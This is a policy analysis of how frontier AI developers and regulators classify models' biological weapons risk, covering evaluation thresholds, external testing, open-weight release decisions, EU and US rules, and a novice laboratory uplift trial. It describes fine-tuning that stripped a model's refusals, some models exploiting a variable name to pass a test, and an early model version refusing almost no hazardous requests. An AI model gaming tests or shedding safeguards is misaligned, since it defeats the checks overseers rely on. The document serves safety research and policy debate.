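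EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system card also lists its latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the companion GPT-6.2 Sol as High for biology and chemistry. A High rating alone could be either a precaution or a finding, but up to GPT-6 Astra, at least, OpenAI had not replaced its precaution with a finding based on what novices could do.

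### How OpenAI ruled out Critical

OpenAI relied mainly on expert judgement to show that ChatGPT agent was not Critical. Specialists from Signature Science, a company that works on national security, tested whether a version without safeguards could help create new threats. They rated none of the conversations as Critical. The model summarised published work well but was little more help than existing resources in designing something new and feasible.

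OpenAI later turned to automated tests of biological design. It used three for GPT-5.6, which stayed below the indicative threshold on all of them. For Astra, OpenAI kept one of these tests and added three in which the model must predict the results of unpublished laboratory experiments, which it cannot look up.

| What the model had to predict | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
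| Which variants of a viral shell used to carry genes would assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How single changes would affect the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Laboratory measurements of interactions between viruses and host proteins | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Mutations in an evolving virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

These are rule-out tests. Predicting the effect of one change to a well-studied protein is much easier than designing a dangerous agent, so a model that predicts poorly is unlikely to be able to design one. Astra scored well below three of the thresholds. It came closer on the viral shell test, but scored almost the same as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

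The reasoning is better than the thresholds. OpenAI set the three new thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary and difficult to set. The tests also concentrate on design. None of the four measures the second part of Critical, which concerns a model that carries out the whole process with laboratory equipment. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was given a test closer to that. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of this exploratory test by Sequitur Research, which measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could do alone, using harmless organisms.

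OpenAI dropped two tests whose scores could be misleading. In one, the model saw five similar proteins and had to identify which would bind to a target. Only one in each set did, but the model was not told this. Astra scored 0%, whereas someone who knew there was one right answer could have scored 20% by guessing. Some earlier versions had learned this from a variable name in the test software. In the other test, OpenAI graded DNA designs against another model's predictions, so a high score might have meant only that the two models made the same mistakes.

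In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by GPT-6 models bound to five targets. Designing a binding protein is a different task from picking one out of five near-copies, and neither is close to making a weapon. Still, the result shows that Astra's 0% did not mean such models were poor at protein binding. OpenAI had good reason to replace that test, and the new tests need the same scrutiny.

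### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's examination of GPT-6.2 Astra shows what an outside tester can do before a release. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The 18 days from first access to final report were enough for question sets, agent tasks, refusal tests and hands-on questioning by virologists, but far too few for an uplift trial.

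SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in ability "rather than a distinct step change". GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. It also did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and highly specialised questions. It still scored far above the median human expert in all of these areas.

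The most important finding was that an early version, which SecureBio tested with the classifiers switched off, refused only 2.1% of a set of clearly hazardous requests. Without the classifiers, the only safeguard left was the model's own training to refuse. Earlier models had refused all the requests under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported the result, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had blocked all the requests throughout, so only the backup had failed. The failure still mattered because a user might get past the classifiers, and OpenAI may switch them off for users it has vetted.

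Classifying the model as High would not have revealed this fault. A new version can lose a protection that the previous version had, even if it is classified as High.

### Does an inherited classification still depend on testing?

OpenAI still tests for High capability, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the High and Critical biological evaluations. But it is hard to see how the High tests could now change a flagship model's classification, because each new model is usually at least as capable as the last and the scores are mostly above the thresholds already. OpenAI classified GPT-5 as High even though it showed no clear gain over o3, which was below High.

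The framework makes this kind of inheritance easy. It applies to releases that might plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing safeguards report covers the risks at that threshold. Once OpenAI has such a report for High, it can reuse many of the same protections for the next model. The framework still lists every frontier model as an example of what needs testing, and it calls for a new assessment when conditions change significantly, for example if OpenAI released a model's weights.

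It is reasonable for a newer model to inherit its predecessor's classification. Toxicologists make the same inference when they judge a chemical by a tested relative, and the inference is safer when the newer model is more capable. But OpenAI never had a firm result for ChatGPT agent, the first model in the line. If it was too cautious about that model, it may have repeated the mistake with every successor. The number of later models classified as High is therefore not additional evidence that the first decision was right.

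OpenAI has said that laboratory uplift studies might change its mind, but not what result would be enough. The framework has one other way to relax the safeguards, which doesn't depend on the model's capabilities. If another developer releases a High model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the other developer.

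Tests can still make a difference for smaller models. These don't necessarily match the flagship's ability, so OpenAI can't simply give them the same classification. GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna were the first of OpenAI's smaller, faster models to be classified as High in any category. OpenAI tested them separately and adapted the safeguards to what each could do.

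## Gemini's alert threshold and the testing of open-weight models

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, handles the same uncertainty by setting an alert threshold below each of its main capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines it more closely to judge how near it is to the critical level. Google can do this gradually because it runs its Gemini models on its own computers and can strengthen their safeguards at any time. A developer can't strengthen a model's safeguards this way after publishing its weights.

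### How Google sets the margin

According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the alert threshold should warn the company that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. In a hypothetical example, the critical level is 100 points, models gain up to 5 points a month, and Google does a full assessment every three months. Models could gain 15 points between assessments, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 85. If the rate of progress doubled, Google would have to lower the threshold to 70 or do assessments twice as often, and the framework allows for both.

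Google has not published actual numbers like these. It bases its alert thresholds on test results, expert opinion and other information. It can also change a threshold that a model has just reached, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Changing the threshold makes sense if it was too low. But outsiders don't know where the threshold or the critical level is, so they can't tell whether Google is correcting a mistake or avoiding extra work.

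Google separately allows for doubt about the tests themselves. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that if Google cannot rule out that a model has reached the critical level, it says so and applies safeguards accordingly. This precautionary classification works much like Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model, was the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025) defines the critical level as giving "a low-resourced actor" significant help that substantially increases their ability to cause mass casualties.

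Google says it based the decision mainly on expert judgement and the model's general ability. Eight internal and seven external experts tested the model on scenarios covering everything a poorly resourced attacker would need to do, then estimated how much it would improve a motivated attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

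The other evidence was mixed. Deep Think beat earlier Gemini models on every biology and chemistry question set that Google reported. Its longer answers were often more detailed, but they didn't consistently get through all the most difficult steps. Outside testers had not finished their work, but they had found occasional errors that only an expert would notice. Google concluded that it needed more detailed study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level.

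In the meantime, Google released the model with extra safeguards that blocked dangerous answers and limited how many requests a user could make. An automated system flagged suspicious use for human review, and Google could disable the accounts of people who misused the model. Before the launch, an internal council reviewed the company's argument that these measures dealt with the risks. Google did not need to improve security for the model's weights, because it already met the standard the company had set for the critical level.

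### Gemini 3 Pro and later models

In November 2025, Google reported that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level. Google did not publish the analysis, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Anthropic and OpenAI have not resolved their first precautionary classifications through further analysis.

Google had also changed its definition of the critical level in September. The level now depends on whether a model's help to attackers with low to medium resources would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" in a set of scenarios. Google considers this closer to real-world harm than measuring ability alone, but it makes the classification depend on estimates of harm that Google describes as highly uncertain.

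Under the new rules, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached. Yet on biology question sets, it did better than Deep Think on practical laboratory questions and about the same on the Virology Capabilities Test. The new definition therefore probably explains part of the lower classification.

Google had further evidence from experts, who found that the model mainly saved time by summarising public information and that its answers lacked the detail an attacker would need. An outside evaluator found that the model saved time for people with technical training but gave others little help and sometimes made them do worse. Google also considered early results from a laboratory uplift trial that included an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

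Google kept its precautionary safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro anyway. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that it did the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also below the critical level. The paper also reports that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for these weapons, but according to Google's own report, it had reached only the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Keeping the safeguards is reasonable, since Google had already built them. But reaching the alert threshold makes less difference if models below it get the same safeguards.

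In April 2026 Google added a lower level for these weapons, the Tracked Capability Level, for models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". This level has its own safeguards, unlike the alert threshold, which serves as a warning about the critical level. Google scales these safeguards to the smaller harm and does not require the formal safety case it requires at the critical level.

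Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers assessments of Argon against both levels. Google initially withheld the model from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, went on general release on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Neither decision shows how Google classified either model in biology, because a company may restrict a model for other reasons, and Google's framework allows it to release a model at either level if the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

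### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced a harder decision in August 2025, as it prepared to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion model. Developers had usually assessed open-weight models by checking how often they refused dangerous requests. But anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it (train it further), so an attacker may use a less safe version than the one released.

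OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions: whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model until it reached High capability, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The second question matters because a developer can do little after the release, but it can decide beforehand whether to add the model to those already in circulation.

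In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible on biology tasks with a web browser. They were simulating a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They did not release the retrained model.

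OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High capability, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would presumably be below it as well.

On OpenAI's four tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three. It could not match experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. On SecureBio's four question sets, Wallace and colleagues found that it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. On most tests, at least one other open-weight model scored close to gpt-oss before fine-tuning.

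The comparison with the Chinese models probably exaggerates the advantage of gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models. But the study may have underestimated what attackers could eventually do with gpt-oss. The researchers had limited training data and simple tools, and they acknowledge that better tools might bring out more ability. OpenAI could not change the model in response to such improvements once the weights were public.

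OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after fine-tuning, and the company published the weights. The result supports the narrower conclusion that the fine-tuned model was roughly as capable as o3. In the same month, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High, although that model also performed much like o3 in biology.

By that standard, OpenAI could have classified gpt-oss as High too. GPT-5 and gpt-oss were not equally capable overall, and GPT-5 made far fewer factual errors than o3, so the decisions don't strictly contradict each other. Still, OpenAI left less margin for error with gpt-oss, whose release it could not undo. For GPT-5, the precaution meant using safeguards OpenAI had already built for ChatGPT agent, but for gpt-oss it would probably have meant cancelling or delaying the release.

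### Meta's Code World Model

Meta tested its own open-weight programming model less thoroughly. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (11 May 2026) compares the model with Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b. The table shows the scores, in per cent, on four of the biology tests.

| Test | Human experts | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
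| Virology troubleshooting | 22.0 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 40.7 | 23.8 |
| Human pathogens | 31.0 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 48.1 | 31.2 |
| Molecular biology | 33.0 | 41.8 | 38.5 | 47.4 | 32.7 |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | not given | 15.9 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 17.7 |

Meta's statement that Code World Model consistently performed "at or below the level" of the other three models is not quite right. It beat two of them at finding errors in protocols, and its lead over Qwen3-Coder was larger than the margins of error. But it was well behind gpt-oss-120b on all four tests, which supports Meta's main conclusion that publishing the weights would add little risk. Meta rated the risk "moderate" and released the model.

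Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not fine-tune the model as an attacker might. This is a poor assumption for open weights, because one skilled person can remove a model's refusals and publish the result for everyone else. Wallace and colleagues note that such versions of many open models are already available.

Leaving out fine-tuning probably mattered less for Meta's model than it would have for gpt-oss, because most of the biology gains in OpenAI's study came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and Meta saw few refusals in its tests. Meta says it intends to include fine-tuning in future evaluations.

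### Chinese open-weight models

Less is known about biological testing by Chinese developers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) listed no biological or chemical tests for DeepSeek R1, while Anthropic and Google had published results for their models. It predates any testing that DeepSeek or other Chinese companies have done in 2026.

Some evidence about the models comes from their developers' competitors. In Meta's tests, Qwen3-Coder, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored slightly above human experts on virology troubleshooting, human pathogens and molecular biology, though the differences were within the margins of error. It scored below experts on troubleshooting published protocols and working with biological sequences. In OpenAI's study, Kimi K2 did about as well on tacit knowledge as the fine-tuned gpt-oss. But OpenAI and Meta tested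 the Chinese models as released, so fine-tuned versions might do better.

A developer that does no biological testing will find nothing that calls for caution, so it can publish its model without having to justify the decision. European law, by contrast, does not presume that a pathogen is harmless because it is unlisted.

### Why High would mean withholding the weights

If OpenAI had provisionally classified gpt-oss as High, it could not have relied on the safeguards it used for ChatGPT agent. Classifiers, monitoring and account rules run on the developer's computers, so someone using a downloaded copy can leave them out. Refusal training comes with the weights, but Wallace and colleagues reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero with little loss of general ability.

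High-level safeguards also include protecting the weights from theft. For a model at its critical level, Google recommends securing the weights against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, among others. Publishing the weights makes them available to those same groups. Google's framework still lets the company waive this protection if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks.

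A developer can also remove hazardous material from the training data, which would leave less knowledge for an attacker to recover. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of some biological material. Yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had similar general ability without this reduction in its biological data. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the reduction had no substantial effect, and expect that developers will need new methods to keep releasing open models safely.

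A developer could withhold the weights temporarily, offering the model through its own service with safeguards while it runs an uplift trial, then publish them if the result is reassuring. It could not publish the weights first and withdraw them later, because it cannot recall downloaded copies. Even a temporary classification could therefore delay the release of the weights by months, by which time the model might be out of date.

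### The case for release

Researchers can study and modify an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Meta gives this as a reason for publishing Code World Model, whose code is also open. Withholding such a model denies those benefits to everyone, including the many users with no interest in pathogens.

Withholding a model may do little for safety if similar models are already available. An attacker refused by one model can try another, which Marshall and colleagues call "safeguard arbitrage". For example, anyone looking for help with biology would do better with gpt-oss-120b than with Code World Model. This argument could still be right even though the companies that make it benefit from it.

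The weakness of the argument is that it can justify a long series of releases. If each new model may score 3 points higher than the best one already available, ten releases can raise the best score by 30 points, even though each increase seems insignificant. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because other open models were nearly as good, and Meta then included gpt-oss in its own baseline for existing risk. Wallace and colleagues warn that small advances could take open models to High or Critical in this way, and recommend judging each release by its absolute risk as well as by the risk it adds.

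## What European and American rules presume about untested models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each wrote the rules behind their own precautions. Governments have since passed laws for the most advanced models, and these apply before anyone knows what a given model can do in biology. European law starts from the amount of computation used in training. In the United States, state laws require companies to publish their safety plans, while the federal government has relied on voluntary agreements and otherwise improvised.

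### Europe's presumption of systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure this reliably before a model is finished, so the law uses training computation as a substitute. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 2026, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

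Developers can estimate this number in advance. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to trigger the presumption. A model half that size trained on the same data would fall below the threshold.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that this can happen before training is complete, when there is no finished model to test.

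The provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument must be based on the model's capabilities. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the classification stands if the Commission finds the argument insufficient. Showing that a model is poor at biology would not be enough, because systemic risk also covers dangers such as large cyberattacks.

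The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model that used less computation. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons.

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the provider of a model with this classification four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by testing it as an attacker would. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The article does not mention biology or require any particular safeguard, such as classifiers.

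The presumption therefore requires the provider to investigate, but it is not a finding about the model's capability in biology. A High classification at OpenAI, by contrast, determines which safeguards the company uses.

Computation is also becoming less useful for picking out the most advanced models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the 10²⁵ threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which dates from 2023. The Commission has the power to do so, but the figure in the official text was still the same in July.

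### What the Code of Practice requires under uncertainty

Most of the detail is in a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance another way. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess. One is that a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to develop.

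For each of these risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based mainly on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The model may improve after the assessment, or other sources of risk may change.
- The tests may have failed to bring out everything the model can do.
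- Users may find ways around the safeguards.

The Code does not set the size of the margin. It requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and that the developer justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Suppose a developer's tier begins at 80% on some laboratory test and its new model scores 74%. If the developer allows 10 points for poor elicitation, it has to treat the model as having reached the tier, but if it allows only 5, it can clear the same model.

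A signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must take the necessary steps, which can include adding safeguards, restricting access, or withholding or recalling the model, and then reassess the risk. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that no one can yet assess fully from the scientific data. But that passage is in the preamble, and the only practical step it bases on the principle is to consider current trends when identifying risks.

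The report to the AI Office must also describe foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification would no longer hold. Companies only have to publish summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk. If they published the conditions, outsiders would know more about what might change a classification than Anthropic or OpenAI has told them.

The Code also affects how long testing takes. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio had less time than that with GPT-6.2 Astra, although OpenAI's own tests may have taken longer. The Code lists uplift studies, which can take months, as a possible method but does not require them.

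A developer can reuse an accepted model's assessment and skip outside testing if its new model scores no higher on a set of quick tests and it knows of no other reason to expect more risk. A model less capable than one already available for download is also exempt from the Code's security requirements. This exemption is sensible for a single model, but each more capable open release extends it to more of the models that follow.

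The Commission could not enforce any of these duties until August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

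### How biological models can fall outside the rules

The AI Act's duties on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, so it is unclear whether they cover models trained on proteins or genes. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or predicting the weather, does not count, however much computation its training used.

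*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines one such model, ESM3, which can complete or design proteins from partial information about their sequence, structure and function. The researchers judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they call this judgement subjective and cite others who doubt that such tools add much risk. They conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, mainly because the model does not use human language.

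They mistakenly attribute 1.07 × 10²⁴ training operations to the smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download. EvolutionaryScale, the model's developer, reported that figure for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb above, a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 771 billion tokens would need only about 6 × 10²¹ operations. The downloadable version therefore probably fails both the computation and language parts of the Commission's criterion, while the largest fails only the language part.

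*Biological AI is slipping through Europe's AI law for now*, an article in *Tech Policy Press*, is more optimistic. It argues that protein sequences could count as a language, and that the AI Office need only say so. The guidelines also allow exceptions for models that miss the criterion but clearly have general capabilities. However, the Commission says it chose language because language is used to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which suggests it meant human language.

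The Commission might also designate ESM3 as a systemic risk. The Act's criteria for designation, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mention biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs or outputs, so legislators evidently had such models in mind. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so this too depends on whether ESM3 is one. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle that question.

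### The American order of 2023

The United States once had a rule specifically for biological models. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Such models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so the higher threshold alone would have missed nearly all of them. The order would have covered the largest version of ESM3, but probably not the downloadable one.

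Companies had to report their security measures and safety test results, but they did not have to pass the tests or add safeguards if the results were unclear. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The *AI enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* describes its replacement as shifting American policy towards removing regulatory barriers.

The table compares the thresholds.

| Rule | Training computation | Main consequence |
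|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | more than 10²³ operations, and generates language, or images or video from text | documentation and copyright duties |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | more than 10²⁵ | risk assessment, mitigation, incident reports, security |
| US order of 2023, revoked | more than 10²⁶ | reports to the government |
| US order of 2023, biological sequence data, revoked | more than 10²³ | reports to the government |
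| California | more than 10²⁶ | published reports and, for the largest companies, a published safety framework |

### State law in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment.

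The Act lets the company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, but the company must then follow the framework it has published and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. So if a company promises in its framework to apply stronger safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, ignoring that promise could break the law. The company can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

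New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It set a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is shorter than California's.

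### Federal testing and improvised restrictions

US federal testing of AI models before release has depended mainly on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to new models before and after release. Congress had not required such tests by December 2026.

The government has nevertheless intervened in releases. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, after Anthropic released Fable to the public, officials feared that users could get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted the restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a preview, reportedly only to users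 the White House had approved.

Both episodes seem to have been mainly about computer security. They show that officials can delay or restrict a release before they have conclusive evidence, but no published rule specified what test result would lead to a restriction or end one.

In October 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, which covers biosecurity among other risks. It calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. But the accord is voluntary, and Panjabi notes in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) that it leaves companies largely free to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

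None of these European or American rules requires a developer to classify a model as high capability in biology while its tests are pending. The European Code comes closest, since a signatory that cannot show that the risk is acceptable must act. Treating the model as high capability is one way to comply, but the signatory can also limit access or do more tests. It also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. American chemical law is stricter, because the EPA must restrict a new chemical that it lacks the information to evaluate.

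### Proposals to settle the response in advance

In October 2026, GovAI criticised the European rules for leaving providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks, document them and report them to the AI Office. Different methods and baselines make the results hard to compare. Regulators also have little information about how companies respond to a worrying finding, or about the risks of giving trusted users fuller access.

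GovAI's priorities include linking each capability threshold to a named response. For example, a company might state that it will run classifiers on every conversation with a model above a certain level. Regulators could then check whether the company kept that commitment. GovAI also wants companies to report uplift in a standard format. Some of its nine recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

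A rule that specified the response would still leave a gap if it applied only to models that had definitely crossed the threshold. It would not have required any safeguards for Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, because neither had been shown to cross its threshold. The rule would also have to specify the response when a developer cannot tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

*Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a December report from the research organisation RAND (Lee et al., 2026), proposes a similar scheme for specialised biological tools. Under its "if-then" rules, policymakers would take a particular action if a tool gained a particular hazardous capability. Some of the actions would prepare for a capability before any tool has it. The report argues that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in this way. Such rules could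 cover models like ESM3, which a threshold based on computation or human language can miss.

Panjabi used this method in government in 2023. After bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia, he advised against alerting the president immediately. Officials had agreed beforehand that the trigger would be sustained spread between people, and hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases. For AI, one of Panjabi's proposed triggers is evidence that someone without advanced training has used a model to solve experimental problems that once needed an expert's judgement.

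That trigger would prevent overreaction to a high score on a question set, but it depends on evidence that might take months to collect or might come from actual misuse. Officials in Cambodia could check hospital data quickly while they waited. An AI developer with a model ready for release has no equally quick check.

SecureBio focuses on who does the testing, and wants the federal government to require an independent biological evaluation of any model it buys or uses. Some developers already let outside evaluators examine their models, but often set the scope themselves and have no general duty to act on the findings. Under SecureBio's proposal, developers that submit their models for testing and address the risks would get some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio also proposes denying unverified users access to advanced biological capabilities by default.

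The purchasing rule would be easier to introduce than a licence requirement for every model, but it would not cover developers that sell nothing to the government, including most foreign publishers of open-weight models. Protection from lawsuits could attract more developers, though it might also shield a developer whose model had passed a poor test. SecureBio acknowledges that policymakers would still have to decide who may declare that a model has crossed a threshold and what should happen next.

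## What later studies found about biological assistance from these models

When Anthropic and OpenAI took their precautions in 2025, both were waiting for laboratory studies that might show whether their models helped beginners. In a large study already under way that summer, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, had 153 beginners work in a laboratory for eight weeks, about half of them with access to leading AI models. Those models included Claude Opus 4 and, for the last few weeks, GPT-5, both of which the companies had classified as a precaution.

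### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results of a trial resembling one that Luca Righetti, one of the paper's senior authors, had called for in 2024. Most participants were undergraduates, half of them came from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

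Participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that is not known to cause disease, and measuring RNA. These tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Nobody showed them how to use the equipment, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

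The preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

The secondary results were slightly better for AI. In the group with models, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant, but this comparison leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the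 AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the trial's best single estimate, but it is weaker evidence than a result from an analysis planned in advance.

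### What the result can exclude

Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, so the main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they found, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. They had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised it to about 17%.

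The trial's confidence interval is compatible with AI having cut the success rate to under 2% or raised it to about 17%. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make beginners five times as likely to succeed, but it does not show that they made no difference. It also does not establish whether Opus 4 or GPT-5 had reached its developer's threshold, because neither company has said what success rate would count as "significant" or "meaningful" help.

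The trial also differed from a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials. They did the tasks separately and received ready-made DNA for the virus task instead of using what they had assembled. An attacker would face more obstacles, some of which AI might help with, and might also have more than eight weeks.

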